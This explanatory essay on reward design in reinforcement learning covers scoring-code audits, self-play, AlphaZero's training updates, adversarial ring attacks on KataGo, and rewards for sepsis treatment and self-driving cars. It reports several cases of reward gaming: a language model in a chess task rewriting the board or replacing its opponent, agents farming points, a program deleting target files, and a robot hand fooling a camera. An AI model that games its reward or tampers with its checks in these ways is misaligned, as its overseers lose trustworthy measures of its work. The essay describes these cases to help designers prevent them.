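2. List everything the scoring code reads. Include files, clocks, signals from the opponent's program and any estimate that comes from the learner.
3. For each action, ask whether it can change anything the scoring code reads, other than through a legal move.
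4. Write down what the score takes for granted, such as who is choosing the moves and who the opponent is. Ask whether any action could make those assumptions false.

The audit includes the question about assumptions because the StarCraft agents would have passed without it. The scoring code read the result of the battle, and only legal moves had affected that result.

An action can also affect the scores of other learners. Lehman and colleagues describe an experiment that scored evolving programs on how closely their output matched target files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave perfect scores to that program and all its peers. Checking item 3 would have revealed this problem, since the programs could delete files that the scoring code needed.

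For physical equipment, even listing every possible action is hard. *AI Finds A Way* recounts how Bird and Layzell used simulated evolution to design an electronic oscillator, a circuit that produces a steady wave. One high-scoring circuit turned out to be a radio receiver that amplified signals from nearby computers. A complete list of actions would have had to include using the circuit board as an antenna.

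Here is the audit for AlphaZero's chess training and for the Palisade set-up:

| | AlphaZero | Palisade's chess task |
|---|---|---|
| What can the learner do? | Choose a legal move, or resign | Run shell commands, including the script that submits moves |
| What determines the result? | The final position, the game's history and length, or a resignation | The stored position, the game software and whether the engine resigns |
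| Can an action change this without a legal move? | Only by resigning | Yes, by rewriting the stored position |
| Can the learner change who is playing? | No, the same network plays both sides | Yes, by replacing the opponent or running another engine to choose its own moves |

The rules of chess and Go allow resignation, but resigning makes the result depend on the network's own estimate of who is winning. Silver and colleagues followed AlphaGo Zero's training procedure except where they stated otherwise, so AlphaZero presumably resigned training games that looked hopeless. Resigning gives the win to the other side, which the same network is playing. If the network wrongly estimates that Black is losing, Black resigns, and the recorded result seems to confirm the mistake.

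Something similar happened in ELF OpenGo, a public reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go. Tian, Ma and colleagues (2019) report that early in training the network overestimated White's chances, so Black resigned too soon and the training games became less varied. They warn that this could have created a feedback loop. Their software corrected the problem by training on equal numbers of games won by Black and by White, and the network's predictions recovered.

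Balancing the wins restores variety, but it doesn't show whether a player who resigned would have lost. AlphaGo Zero's developers checked this by turning off resignation in 10 per cent of training games. They set the resignation threshold so that the player could have won fewer than 5 per cent of resigned games. A designer who wants the rules to decide every result can turn off resignation completely, as KataGo's training does.

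The Palisade set-up needs larger changes. An engineer could run the game and the engine on a separate machine that accepts one move at a time and rejects illegal ones. This would stop the model from rewriting the position or replacing its opponent. With shell access, it could still run another chess engine and copy the moves, so the engineer would also have to remove the shell to be sure the model was choosing its own moves.

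An easier safeguard is to record the moves where the model can't alter them, and replay them from the starting position when the game ends. This would catch an overwritten board, because the recorded moves wouldn't lead to it. It wouldn't catch a weaker engine playing in place of Stockfish, because that engine's moves would also be legal.

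## Using self-play so that wins and losses can teach at every level

A closed interface ensures that every recorded win is real, but it doesn't help the learner win. A random player who loses every game to a master learns nothing, because every game earns the same −1.

### How much one result can carry

Information theory limits what a learner can get from a single result. If the learner wins with probability $p$ and otherwise loses, the result carries on average at most

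$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

| Chance of winning | Bits per game | Games needed for one bit |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 1 |
| 10% | 0.47 | 2 |
| 1% | 0.081 | 12 |
| 0.1% | 0.011 | 88 |
| 0 | 0 | No number is enough |

The formula is symmetrical, so a program that wins 999 games in a thousand gets as little information from its results as one that loses 999. If draws are possible, the maximum rises to 1.58 bits, reached when wins, losses and draws are equally likely.

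On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel pointed out to Jang that a learner starting from nothing spends most of its training with a very low success rate. Jang added that it might not succeed even once.

The formula measures only how uncertain a result is. A coin toss also carries one bit, but nobody gets better at tossing coins by studying the results. So an even chance of winning helps the learner but doesn't guarantee improvement.

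### An opponent that keeps pace

In self-play the learner always meets an opponent of about its own strength, so its chance of winning stays near 50 per cent throughout training. At the start both sides play at random, but every game of Go still has a winner because Tromp-Taylor scoring works on any board. Jang says that 50,000 random games on a small board are enough to train a fairly good value function, since many of them end in positions that look like the ends of real games.

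In self-play, the opponent improves along with the learner. This creates a curriculum, a sequence of tasks that get harder as the learner gets better, without anyone having to design it. AlphaGo Zero generated its games with the best network so far, and replaced that network only when a new one won at least 55 per cent of games against it. Silver and colleagues dropped this test for AlphaZero, which always used its latest network for both players.

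Without self-play, researchers have to arrange a curriculum of progressively stronger opponents. When Wang and colleagues trained attackers against KataGo, the attackers started as random networks, which would have lost almost every game against the full-strength program. The researchers therefore matched them first against a version from early in KataGo's training, and moved to a later one whenever the attacker's win rate passed a threshold. They also gradually increased how far KataGo searched. They could use the earlier versions only because KataGo's developers had published its whole training history. The attackers could learn a little from lost games too, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict things such as which player ends up owning each point.

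### NetHack, where almost nobody wins

NetHack is a one-player dungeon game, so there is no opponent to match to the learner's skill. Winning, which players call *ascending*, requires getting through about 50 levels, retrieving an amulet and escaping with it. A winning game can last hundreds of thousands of steps. A player whose character dies starts again in a newly generated dungeon.

A program can easily detect an ascension, so a reward of 1 for ascending and 0 for anything else would match the goal exactly. But *diff History for Neural Language Agents* (2023) reports that only about 0.96 per cent of games on one public server in January 2024 ended in ascension. At that rate, a result carries about 0.08 bits of information on average. A program that presses keys at random will almost certainly never ascend, so its results carry almost no information.

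Researchers therefore usually reward NetHack's own score, which rises as the player kills monsters, collects gold and goes deeper into the dungeon. *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which introduced the standard software for training agents on the game, questioned whether such a reward could train an agent to win.

A contest at the 2021 NeurIPS conference tested this. Hambro, Mohanty and colleagues (2022) explain in *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* that the organisers ranked entries by number of ascensions and used median score to break ties. No entry ascended, so the ranking depended on median score.

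*AI Finds A Way* reports that many high-scoring agents in the contest learned to "camp" on the early levels and kill monsters there instead of heading for the amulet. Only some of them learned this, because a proxy can mislead programmers as well as learning agents. The top three entries were hand-written programs, and Hambro and colleagues describe agents whose makers deliberately kept them on the upper levels. This protected weak characters, who were dragging down the median, but it probably also caused many deaths from starvation, because an agent that doesn't explore runs out of food. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the winning program, AutoAscend, stayed on the first level until its character reached experience level 8 and then went down quickly, which may also have been sensible preparation for the deeper levels.

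Score is still a reasonable sign of good play among people. In a sample of 20,000 human games that ended in ascension, the average score was 6.98 million, while the contest winner's median was 5,300. But those people were trying to ascend, and they earned points along the way. Some experts try to ascend with as low a score as possible, and the minimum is 12,200.

*Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) still uses score as a proxy, with the change in score at each step as the reward. It also reports a separate measure of progress, based on how likely human players were to ascend after getting equally far.

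*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra won the game in September 2026 on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Astra had written the software that connected it to the game. Three win-or-lose results carry at most three bits of information, so almost everything Astra knew about NetHack must have come from elsewhere, such as the text it was trained on.

A program that starts from nothing can also learn a one-player game if it wins often enough. *Amber Eye*, by 8e9f, describes a program that learned the card game Slay the Spire with AlphaZero's methods, playing about 13.8 million games in a month on a desktop computer. It then won 90 of 100 test games. But 8e9f discusses reward shaping as part of the training, so wins alone may not have been enough.

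### Points in place of finishing the race

Designers sometimes reward an agent for points even when the goal is much easier to reach than an ascension. In CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game, a player wins by finishing ahead of the other boats but also collects points for hitting targets along the course. *AI Finds A Way* retells how Amodei and colleagues trained an agent to maximize the score in 2016, as was usual with video games. They assumed the score would reflect how well the agent raced.

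The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over three targets each time they reappeared, so it never needed to finish the race. It caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but it scored 20 per cent higher on average than human players.

Something similar happened in the StarCraft battles where the agents later ran off the map. The designers rewarded damage to enemy units, including their shields. Some enemies' shields slowly recharged, so the agents let them recover and then hit them again.

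Both rewards gave points for progress but took none away when the progress was undone. *Potential-based shaping*, which Ng and colleagues described in 1999, does take them away, and it leaves the best policy unchanged. Without discounting, its bonuses add up to zero over any loop that returns to the same state. If the potential $\phi$ were the total damage to enemy shields, knocking off 10 points would earn 10, and letting them recharge would lose 10. If $\phi$ were a boat's distance along the course, a lap of the lagoon would earn no net bonus.

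But this kind of shaping doesn't make NetHack's goal any easier to reach. Suppose $\phi$ is the score so far and is set to 0 once the game is over. A character who camps, collects 5,000 points and starves gets +5,000 along the way and −5,000 at the end. Another who dies fighting on level 10 loses a different amount at the end but also finishes with zero. Every game without an ascension has the same return, just as it would if the designer rewarded only ascension. The bonuses arrive before the final result, so they may help guide early exploration, but the returns don't distinguish failed games that came close to winning from those that didn't.

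### How one result becomes credit for each move

Even between equal players, a game of 300 moves has only one result, and the program has to infer from it how good each position was. TD-Gammon did this with *temporal-difference learning*, and its strongest 1995 version trained on 1.5 million games of backgammon against itself. The table update for tic-tac-toe is the simplest example of this method.

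TD-Gammon used a neural network instead of a table, and it let a surprise affect several earlier positions at once. For a table, the change to the value of the position at step $k$ would be

$$\Delta V(s_k)=\alpha\sum_{t=k}^{T-1}\lambda^{t-k}\,[V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t)],$$

where $V(s_T)$ is the result. The number $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly credit fades as it travels back.

For example, suppose a program predicts winning chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 in its last three positions and then wins, which counts as 1. The successive increases are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2. With $\alpha=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.7$, the prediction for the first of these positions rises by $0.1\times(0.1+0.7\times0.2+0.49\times0.2)\approx0.034$.

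| Value before the update | After, with λ = 0 | After, with λ = 0.7 | After, with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.510 | 0.534 | 0.550 |
| 0.60 | 0.620 | 0.634 | 0.640 |
| 0.80 | 0.820 | 0.820 | 0.820 |

With $\lambda=1$, the value of every position moves a tenth of the way to the final result, however early in the game the position occurred. AlphaZero trains its value estimate this way, comparing its prediction for each position directly with the result of the game.

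AlphaZero trains its policy differently, with targets that come from its tree search. Each simulation starts from the current position and repeatedly picks the move with the largest value of

$$Q(s,a)+c\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N}}{1+N_a}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average value found so far after the move, $P$ is the probability the network gives the move, $N$ is the number of visits to the position, and $N_a$ is the number of visits to the move. The constant $c$ sets how much the search explores.

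Suppose the network gives moves A, B and C probabilities of 50, 30 and 20 per cent. After 100 simulations, A has 80 visits and an average value of 0.1, while B has 4 visits and an average value of 0.3. With $c=1$, A scores $0.1+0.5\times10/81=0.16$ and B scores $0.3+0.3\times10/5=0.9$. The search therefore visits B more often. If B continues to do well, A, B and C might have 160, 560 and 80 visits after 800 simulations.

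Dividing by 800 gives the target probabilities $\boldsymbol\pi$, in this case 20, 70 and 10 per cent. AlphaZero's network, with move probabilities $\mathbf p$ and a predicted result $v$, learns by reducing the loss

$$l=(z-v)^2-\boldsymbol\pi^{\top}\log\mathbf p+c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2,$$

where $z$ is the actual result. The last term, with its own constant $c$, discourages large weights $\theta$.

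Suppose the network predicted $v=0.2$ and the program then won, so $z=1$. For simplicity, we ignore the last term and treat $v$ and the raw scores behind the probabilities as numbers that training can adjust directly. With a step size of 0.1, $v$ rises by $0.1\times2\times(1-0.2)=0.16$. The raw scores change by $0.1\times(\boldsymbol\pi-\mathbf p)$, which is −0.03, +0.04 and −0.01.

| | Before | Target | After one update |
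|---|---|---|---|
| Move A | 50% | 20% | 48.7% |
| Move B | 30% | 70% | 31.4% |
| Move C | 20% | 10% | 19.9% |
| Predicted result | 0.20 | 1 | 0.36 |

If the program had lost the game, $z$ would be −1 and the predicted result would drop to −0.04. But the targets for the moves would be the same, because they come from the search, not from the game's result. AlphaZero can therefore learn better moves from games it loses. Silver and colleagues made 700,000 such updates for each board game, each averaged over 4,096 positions.

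The search can provide these extra targets because it has an exact simulator. Jang warns that the targets are only as good as the value estimates the search uses, and that a search with bad estimates can choose worse moves than the policy did. Early in training, therefore, most of the learning comes from the results of finished games. Jang advises getting the value function right before devoting much computing to search.

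### One result for a whole answer

Language models usually learn from results more crudely. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Jang explains the difference with two equally strong Go players who play 100 games of 300 moves each. One wins 51 to 49 because it happened to find a better move in a single game. Training on every winner's moves would cover about 15,000 moves, only one of which is an improvement.

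Subtracting the average reward makes it easier to tell which moves mattered. If a win then counts as +0.5 and a loss as −0.5, ordinary moves appear about equally often in both, so the rewards credited to them tend to cancel out. It still takes many games for a single good move to stand out.

According to Jang, reinforcement learning for language models normally treats a whole answer as a single action with a single reward. The answer may contain more than 100,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), and if it is correct, training makes all of them more likely, including any mistakes along the way. AlphaZero's search instead gives it a separate target for each move.

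Tree search is harder to use with language than with Go. A search in Go visits the same few promising moves hundreds of times, but a model writing a line of reasoning is unlikely to produce the same thought twice, so visit counts mean little. Estimating how well a half-finished argument will turn out is also harder than estimating who is winning a game of Go. Even so, Jang thinks some form of search may return.

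A right-or-wrong mark on a 10,000-token answer carries at most one bit of information, far less than a model gets from ordinary training on text. According to *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, a model learning to predict text can gain up to 16 bits from each token early in training and still gains a few bits per token later.

Yet, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out, this training often brings strong gains in as few as ten updates. The essay argues that the few bits in a result are all about succeeding at the task, while most of the bits in text prediction concern details that don't affect success. As evidence, it notes that training a model to imitate its own successful answers, token by token, works less well than rewarding success.

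The essay sets aside whether the reward could be wrong, and it accepts that results alone can't teach a model a language from scratch. The model first trains on huge amounts of text so that it gets some answers right. A Go program doesn't need this earlier training because it can win half its games against itself before it knows anything about Go.

### The ring attack on KataGo

Self-play gives a learner informative results only in the positions that its own games reach. Wang and colleagues later trained an attacker that captures a ring of KataGo's stones. It won 95.7 per cent of its games against the version protected from the pass attack when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes KataGo much stronger than the best human players. Against the unprotected version, the attacker won 72 per cent even when KataGo examined ten million positions per move.

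The attacker plays Go so badly that amateurs can beat it, but human experts can learn its trick and use it to beat KataGo without a computer's help. The reward correctly scored each captured ring as a loss, but KataGo had become superhuman without learning to judge such positions.

Idealised forms of self-play reach, in theory, a strategy that no opponent can exploit, but a real program tends to find only the weaknesses that its own style of play exposes. If neither side ever tries to capture a ring-shaped group, for example, training provides no signal to correct mistakes about such groups.

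KataGo's developer began adding ring positions to its training games in December 2022, and the original attacker stopped winning. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then trained new attackers. They also built their own defence by alternating for nine rounds between training KataGo to resist the latest attacker and training the attacker to win again.

| Defence | New attack | Positions KataGo examined per move | Attacker's wins |
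|---|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | Another ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Ring positions in training (December 2023) | A "gift" of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| More attack positions added (May 2024) | A larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A stretched ring | 512 | 81% |

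By one estimate, KataGo is superhuman when it examines as few as 64 positions per move. The stretched-ring attacker used less than 5 per cent of the computing that went into the defended program. People see little difference between the rings and can easily defend against all of them, but KataGo had to learn each variation almost separately.

In the gift attack, KataGo needlessly lets the attacker capture two stones, and the rule against repeating a board position then stops it from recapturing. This happens even though the network had an input that marked which moves the rule forbids.

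Tseng and colleagues also tested whether the type of neural network was to blame. They trained a professional-level Go program with a different type, a vision transformer, and ring attacks beat it too. They now suspect self-play itself, because a program that plays only copies of itself may not explore enough. Tests of a program trained this way should therefore include an attacker trained against a frozen copy of it, as well as games against other strong players.

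### When beating the last version isn't progress

Self-play relies on the assumption that a player who beats its previous version is a better player. The assumption fails in rock-paper-scissors. A program that always plays rock loses to one that always plays paper, which loses to one that always plays scissors, which loses to rock. Each new version wins every game against the previous one, so it would pass AlphaGo Zero's 55 per cent test, but the fourth version is the same as the first.

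Games like this are called *non-transitive*, because A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A. Balduzzi and colleagues showed in 2019 that self-play may never stabilize in them. A year later, Czarnecki and colleagues argued that real games such as Go become more transitive as players get stronger. Wang and colleagues contrasted their own results with that view, because their attacker beats KataGo, KataGo beats amateurs, and amateurs beat the attacker.

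Both may be right. The attacker isn't a strong player in the ordinary sense, so strong players may still rank consistently against each other. But the top player can lose to a weak player that specialises in beating it.

A common remedy is to train the learner against many opponents instead of only its latest self. In rock-paper-scissors, every choice averages zero against an even mixture of the three, so the learner gains nothing by switching from one to another. Jang describes a method of this kind for video games such as StarCraft, where searching ahead is difficult. A separate program learns to beat each fixed opponent in a pool, and the main player then learns to imitate whichever specialist suits the opponent it is facing. This takes much more computation than training a single network against itself, and the player can still lose to a strategy outside the pool.

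### Nim, where the network has nothing to build on

Learning can also stall in a game much simpler than Go. In Nim, players take turns removing any number of counters from one of several piles, and in the usual version whoever takes the last counter wins. The game is easy to simulate on a computer and can't end in a draw.

Nim also has an exact winning strategy. The player writes each pile as a sum of different powers of two, then leaves the opponent a position in which every power appears an even number of times. With piles of 3, 4 and 5, the sums are 2+1, 4 and 4+1. The 4 and the 1 each appear twice, but the 2 appears only once. The winning move is to take two counters from the pile of 3, leaving 1, 4 and 5.

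In *Impartial Games*, Zhou and Riis (2022) found that AlphaZero-style programs learn Nim on small boards but learn much more slowly as piles are added. The programs could master fewer than 10 piles, although Zhou and Riis had expected more than 50. In most positions on a large enough board, the network was no better than chance at choosing moves or predicting the winner.

Zhou and Riis explain this by imagining that part of the board is covered. In chess or Go, the visible part still gives a useful hint about who is winning, so training can start from a rough estimate and refine it. In Nim, hiding a few counters typically leaves no clue about who is winning. If the third pile is hidden and the other two hold 3 and 4 counters, the player to move is losing if the hidden pile holds 7 and winning if it holds any other number. An estimate that is nearly right about the piles can therefore be wrong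 about the result, and a search that relies on such estimates has no useful starting point to improve.

The same difficulty occurs in chess on a small scale. Zhou and Riis tested LCZero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero, on a chess position that works like Nim with piles of 3 and 2. Its network gave a losing pawn move a probability of 50 per cent and the winning move 21 per cent. The search found the right move almost at once because it had to examine only a few positions. On a large Nim board, the end of the game is too far away for search to find the right move this way, although a programmer who knows the strategy can write a perfect player in a few lines of code.

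## Testing a real-world outcome for noise, delay, gaming and missing measurements

Nim is hard to learn even though the result of every game is exact and immediate. Most results outside games have further problems. A hospital can record whether a patient survived, and a taxi company can record whether a car arrived, but luck affects both results, and the hospital may have to wait months for its answer. A learner may also produce the recorded result without doing the job, or the record may leave out much of what the designer wanted. Noise and delay mostly reduce learnability, while gaming and missing measurements reduce fidelity.

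### How many trials a small improvement takes

Suppose a program succeeds at a task half the time, and a new version succeeds 51 per cent of the time. If a developer tries each version 100 times, the worse one will come out ahead in about four comparisons out of ten. The standard formula for the number of trials each version needs is

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_{\beta})^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1-p_2)^2},$$

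where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the success rates and the $z$ terms set how sure the developer wants to be. A common choice is a 5 per cent chance of announcing a difference between two equal versions (the significance level) and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference (the power). The first bracket squared is then $(1.96+0.84)^2\approx7.85$, so

$$n\approx\frac{7.85\times0.4999}{0.0001}\approx39{,}200.$$

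The table gives the time or number of people needed to test both versions. It uses AlphaZero's rate of about 1,360 chess games a second and a rate of one attempt a minute for a robot.

| Success rates | Trials per version | Chess program | Robot | Patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 0.6 seconds | 13 hours | 770 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 2.3 seconds | 2 days | 3,120 |
| 50% and 51% | 39,200 | 1 minute | 54 days | 78,400 |

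If the outcome is survival after 90 days, the last comparison takes at least three months, even if all 78,400 patients fall ill on the same day.

A learning program can act on weak evidence without running this test after each update, because mistakes in different directions tend to cancel out over many updates. But AlphaZero made 700,000 updates for each board game, and a hospital that waited 90 days for the results of each change could make about four changes a year.

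Noise causes a different problem when a developer tries many versions and keeps the one with the best score. If 500 versions all have a true success rate of 50 per cent and each is tested 1,000 times, the luckiest will probably score about 55 per cent. To avoid being misled, the developer can test the winner again on new cases.

### Learning to treat sepsis from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Doctors give patients fluids through a vein and, if that isn't enough, drugs called vasopressors that raise blood pressure. *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports that more than 40 per cent of patients with septic shock, the severe form, die in hospital, and that the right balance between fluids and vasopressors is still debated.

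*The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (Komorowski, Celi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to look for a better balance of doses. The program, called the AI Clinician, learned from the records of 17,083 admissions to intensive care at one American hospital. Every four hours it could recommend one of 25 combinations of doses. Its reward was +100 if the patient was alive 90 days after admission and −100 if not.

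A reward for leaving hospital alive would have counted patients who died soon after discharge as successes. In those records, 11.3 per cent of patients died in hospital and 18.9 per cent died within 90 days, so about two in five deaths came after discharge.

Blood pressure would have been quicker still, since a monitor shows it within minutes. Doctors traditionally aimed for an average arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* says it is becoming clear that a single target doesn't suit every patient. A program rewarded for reaching that target might keep raising the dose to produce a good reading. Delay can therefore also reduce fidelity, because it leads the designer to reward something faster.

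The AI Clinician did very well in its evaluation. Komorowski and colleagues tested it on the records of another 79,073 admissions from 128 hospitals. They used deaths in hospital as the outcome because that database didn't contain deaths at 90 days. They put the value of the doctors' treatment at 56.9 and the value of the AI Clinician's at 84.5.

A gain of 27.6 points is suspiciously large. A survivor scores 200 points more than a patient who dies, so if we ignore discounting, the gain means about 14 extra survivors per 100 patients. Only 16.4 per cent of the patients in the test records had died in hospital, so the AI Clinician would have had to prevent about five in six of those deaths.

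Nobody had treated a patient by following the program, so this figure was an estimate from what doctors had already done. Researchers call this *off-policy evaluation*. The method Komorowski and colleagues used, a form of importance sampling, gives each patient a weight of

$$w=\prod_t\frac{\pi_{\text{new}}(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\text{doctors}}(a_t\mid s_t)}.$$

Here $a_t$ is the dose the patient received at step $t$, $s_t$ is the patient's condition, and each $\pi$ is the probability that a policy would choose that dose. The estimate is a weighted average of the patients' results, with more weight given to patients whose doctors did what the new policy would have done.

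But very few patients may have had such doctors. A record covering 72 hours contains 18 four-hour decisions. Suppose the new policy always recommends one dose, and doctors choose that dose half the time. The chance that they choose it 18 times in a row is $0.5^{18}$, or one in 262,144, so a database of 79,073 admissions would probably contain no complete match. If doctors agreed with the program 80 per cent of the time, it would contain about 1,400. Actual agreement was lower, at about 58 per cent for vasopressors and 36 per cent for fluids. Evaluators can count partial matches by letting the new policy deviate occasionally from its own recommendations, but a few patients can still dominate the average.

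*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018) had examined this difficulty five months earlier, using sepsis as its example. Komorowski and two other developers of the AI Clinician, Leo Celi and Aldo Faisal, co-wrote that critique. *Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2019), a survey, explains that standard estimates may be unreliable when rewards are sparse or the learned policy differs greatly from the doctors'.

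Even with plenty of matching patients, the records can mislead a learner because doctors give the strongest treatment to the sickest people. Here is an invented example in which a drug helps everybody:

| | Given the drug | Not given the drug |
|---|---|---|
| Severe cases | 360 of 900 die (40%) | 50 of 100 die (50%) |
| Mild cases | 5 of 100 die (5%) | 90 of 900 die (10%) |
| All patients | 365 of 1,000 die (36.5%) | 140 of 1,000 die (14%) |

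If a program couldn't distinguish severe cases from mild ones, the drug would appear to kill people. Statisticians call this *confounding*. *Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes a learned policy that recommended less aggressive treatment for patients with severe sepsis, a mistake that confounding could produce.

The AI Clinician had 48 pieces of information about each patient, so it could make much finer distinctions than this example allows. But a doctor at the bedside may notice something that never gets into the record. The same doubt applies to the finding that patients whose doses were close to the AI Clinician's recommendations had the lowest death rate. Those doses may have saved lives, or patients who were already recovering may have been more likely to need ordinary doses.

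A randomised trial would separate these explanations, because it would assign treatments by chance rather than by a doctor's judgement. Komorowski and colleagues said their work would need one. If the estimated benefit were real, about 70 patients in each group would probably be enough to show it. Detecting a more believable drop in 90-day deaths, from 18.9 to 17.9 per cent, would take about 23,600 patients in each group.

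Yu and Huang (2023) wrote in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* that learned treatment still faced "a severe evaluation challenge". They proposed a reward that also included indicators from treatment guidelines and factors linked to death. This gives the learner more feedback before the patient's final outcome, but it makes the reward depend on proxies again.

In 2025, Kalimouttou and colleagues published a study in *JAMA* of a narrower decision, when to add the drug vasopressin for patients in septic shock. Their program recommended starting it earlier than doctors usually did, and patients whose treatment matched the recommendation had about 19 per cent lower odds of dying in hospital. The evidence again came from records rather than from a randomised trial, so it could justify a trial but not replace one.

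### Crashes that are too rare to learn from

A car journey ends within minutes or hours, and it's easy to check whether the car arrived. Serious crashes are the hard part. If two versions of a driving program crash $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ times per kilometre, the distance each has to cover in a comparison is roughly

$$n=\frac{7.85\,(\lambda_1+\lambda_2)}{(\lambda_1-\lambda_2)^2}.$$

Suppose the old version crashes once every 100,000 km and the new one half as often. To test for that difference, each would have to drive about 4.7 million km. For fatal crashes that happen once every 100 million km, close to the rate on American roads, each would have to drive about 4.7 billion km. The two versions would have about 70 fatal crashes between them during that test.

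Developers therefore need to measure something that happens more often. California requires companies to report *disengagements*, when the car's autonomous mode switches off or a safety driver takes over. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2021) points out that a cautious safety driver who takes over early prevents collisions but raises the number of disengagements. The count also doesn't account for how difficult the roads were.

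A simulator can produce thousands of near-crashes without hurting anyone, but it doesn't match reality exactly, so testers still have to measure the crash rate on real roads.

### Several goals in one number

People want a car to do more than arrive without crashing. Knox and colleagues list time, fuel, wear on the vehicle, obeying the law, passenger comfort, and effects on pedestrians and other people outside the car. The designer has to measure each of these and combine them into one number. A passenger, a taxi company and a cyclist might weight them quite differently, as might people in different cities.

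A specification is imperfect even if its weights are only slightly wrong. Suppose the penalty should be 1 point for each minute of driving and 2 for each hard stop, but the designer sets both at 1.

| | Minutes | Hard stops | Score the designer wanted | Score under the reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 20 | 4 | −28 | −24 |
| Policy B | 23 | 2 | −27 | −25 |

The reward favours policy A although the designer would prefer policy B, so the two scores are a hackable pair by Skalse and colleagues' test. Knox and colleagues suggest using money as the common unit. The designer must still choose weights, but people find it easier to argue about the cost of a hard stop in dollars than in points.

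Mistakes in published rewards can be much larger than this. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and examined ten of them closely, mostly by writing to their authors. They asked whether each reward would give a higher score to a car that stayed parked or to one that drove halfway to its destination and crashed. Of the nine rewards for which they could work this out, seven scored the crash higher.

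A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. If the car earns 1 point per kilometre and loses 4 for a crash, then on a 10 km trip a car that crashes halfway gets 5 − 4 = 1 point, while a parked car gets 0.

The same approach reveals how much danger a reward will accept. Let $G$ be the return from a trip, and let $p$ be the chance of arriving safely at which driving is worth exactly as much as staying parked:

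$$G(\text{parked})=p\,G(\text{arrives})+(1-p)\,G(\text{crashes}).$$

If we raise the crash penalty to 20 points, the crashed car gets 5 − 20 = −15 and the car that arrives gets 10, so $p=0.6$. That is three safe trips for every two crashes, or one crash every 20 km. In general, when each kilometre earns 1 point and parking earns nothing, a penalty of $C$ points makes driving score the same as parking at one crash every $C$ kilometres. A designer who wants driving to be worthwhile only if crashes are at least 100,000 km apart has to set the penalty at 100,000 points.

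Knox and colleagues compared the results for the nine published rewards with the crash rates of American drivers. As a very low standard, they estimated the crash rate of drunk drivers aged 16 or 17 by multiplying the ordinary rate at that age by 37. Even the strictest of the nine rewards would score driving above parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as those drunk teenagers, or 74,000 times as often as sober ones. One of the nine came from a racing video game, so real-world safety standards don't apply to it.

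Designers have a good reason to use small penalties, because an untrained program crashes constantly and a realistic penalty may teach it to stay parked and never learn to drive. Knox and colleagues argue that designers shouldn't solve this problem by misstating what they want. They suggest starting with a program that already drives fairly well, or raising the penalty during training until it reaches its true value. They also want researchers to report the true return separately, which would show when a program was doing well only on the easier reward.

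Thirteen of the 19 papers used rewards for ways of driving that usually lead to good results, such as staying near the middle of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes would also discourage a car from moving away from somebody behaving unpredictably at the roadside. One paper reported that its cars didn't take the best line round the track, partly because they were rewarded for staying in the centre.

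All eight groups that described their methods to Knox and colleagues had adjusted the reward by trial and error until the car drove acceptably. Such tuning catches obvious loopholes, and may be why the review found no spectacular failures. But it also fits the reward to one learning method, one set of roads and a certain amount of training. A program that trains longer may find a loophole the designer's shorter tests missed.

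### Measurements that a learner can fool

A reward can tolerate a surprising amount of inaccuracy if the errors are random. Suppose a camera misreads 10 per cent of a robot's attempts at grasping an object, whether they succeeded or failed. A robot that really succeeds with probability $p$ will appear to succeed with probability

$$0.9p+0.1(1-p)=0.1+0.8p.$$

This rises whenever $p$ rises, so the camera still ranks every policy correctly. The errors only slow learning. Telling 50 from 51 per cent now takes about 61,300 trials per version instead of 39,200.

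Measurement errors can put two policies in the wrong order if one policy causes more errors than the other. Suppose robot A succeeds half the time, but holds its hand in a way that makes 30 per cent of its failures look like successes to the camera. Robot B succeeds 60 per cent of the time, and the camera misreads its attempts at the ordinary rate of 10 per cent. A appears to succeed in $0.5\times0.9+0.5\times0.3=60$ per cent of attempts and B in $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=58$ per cent. Training on the camera's readings would favour A, and running more trials would make this wrong ranking more likely.

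In 2017, Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind trained programs on people's preferences. A person watched pairs of short video clips and chose the better one. A model learned to predict those choices, and its predictions became the reward. In one task, a robot hand was supposed to grasp an object. Instead, it learned to place itself between the camera and the object, so that it appeared to the person watching to be holding it.

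The researchers added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge, which stopped this trick. The task allowed every movement the hand made, so checking for closed moves wouldn't have revealed the problem. A designer also has to ask whether an allowed action can change the measurement without changing what it is supposed to measure.

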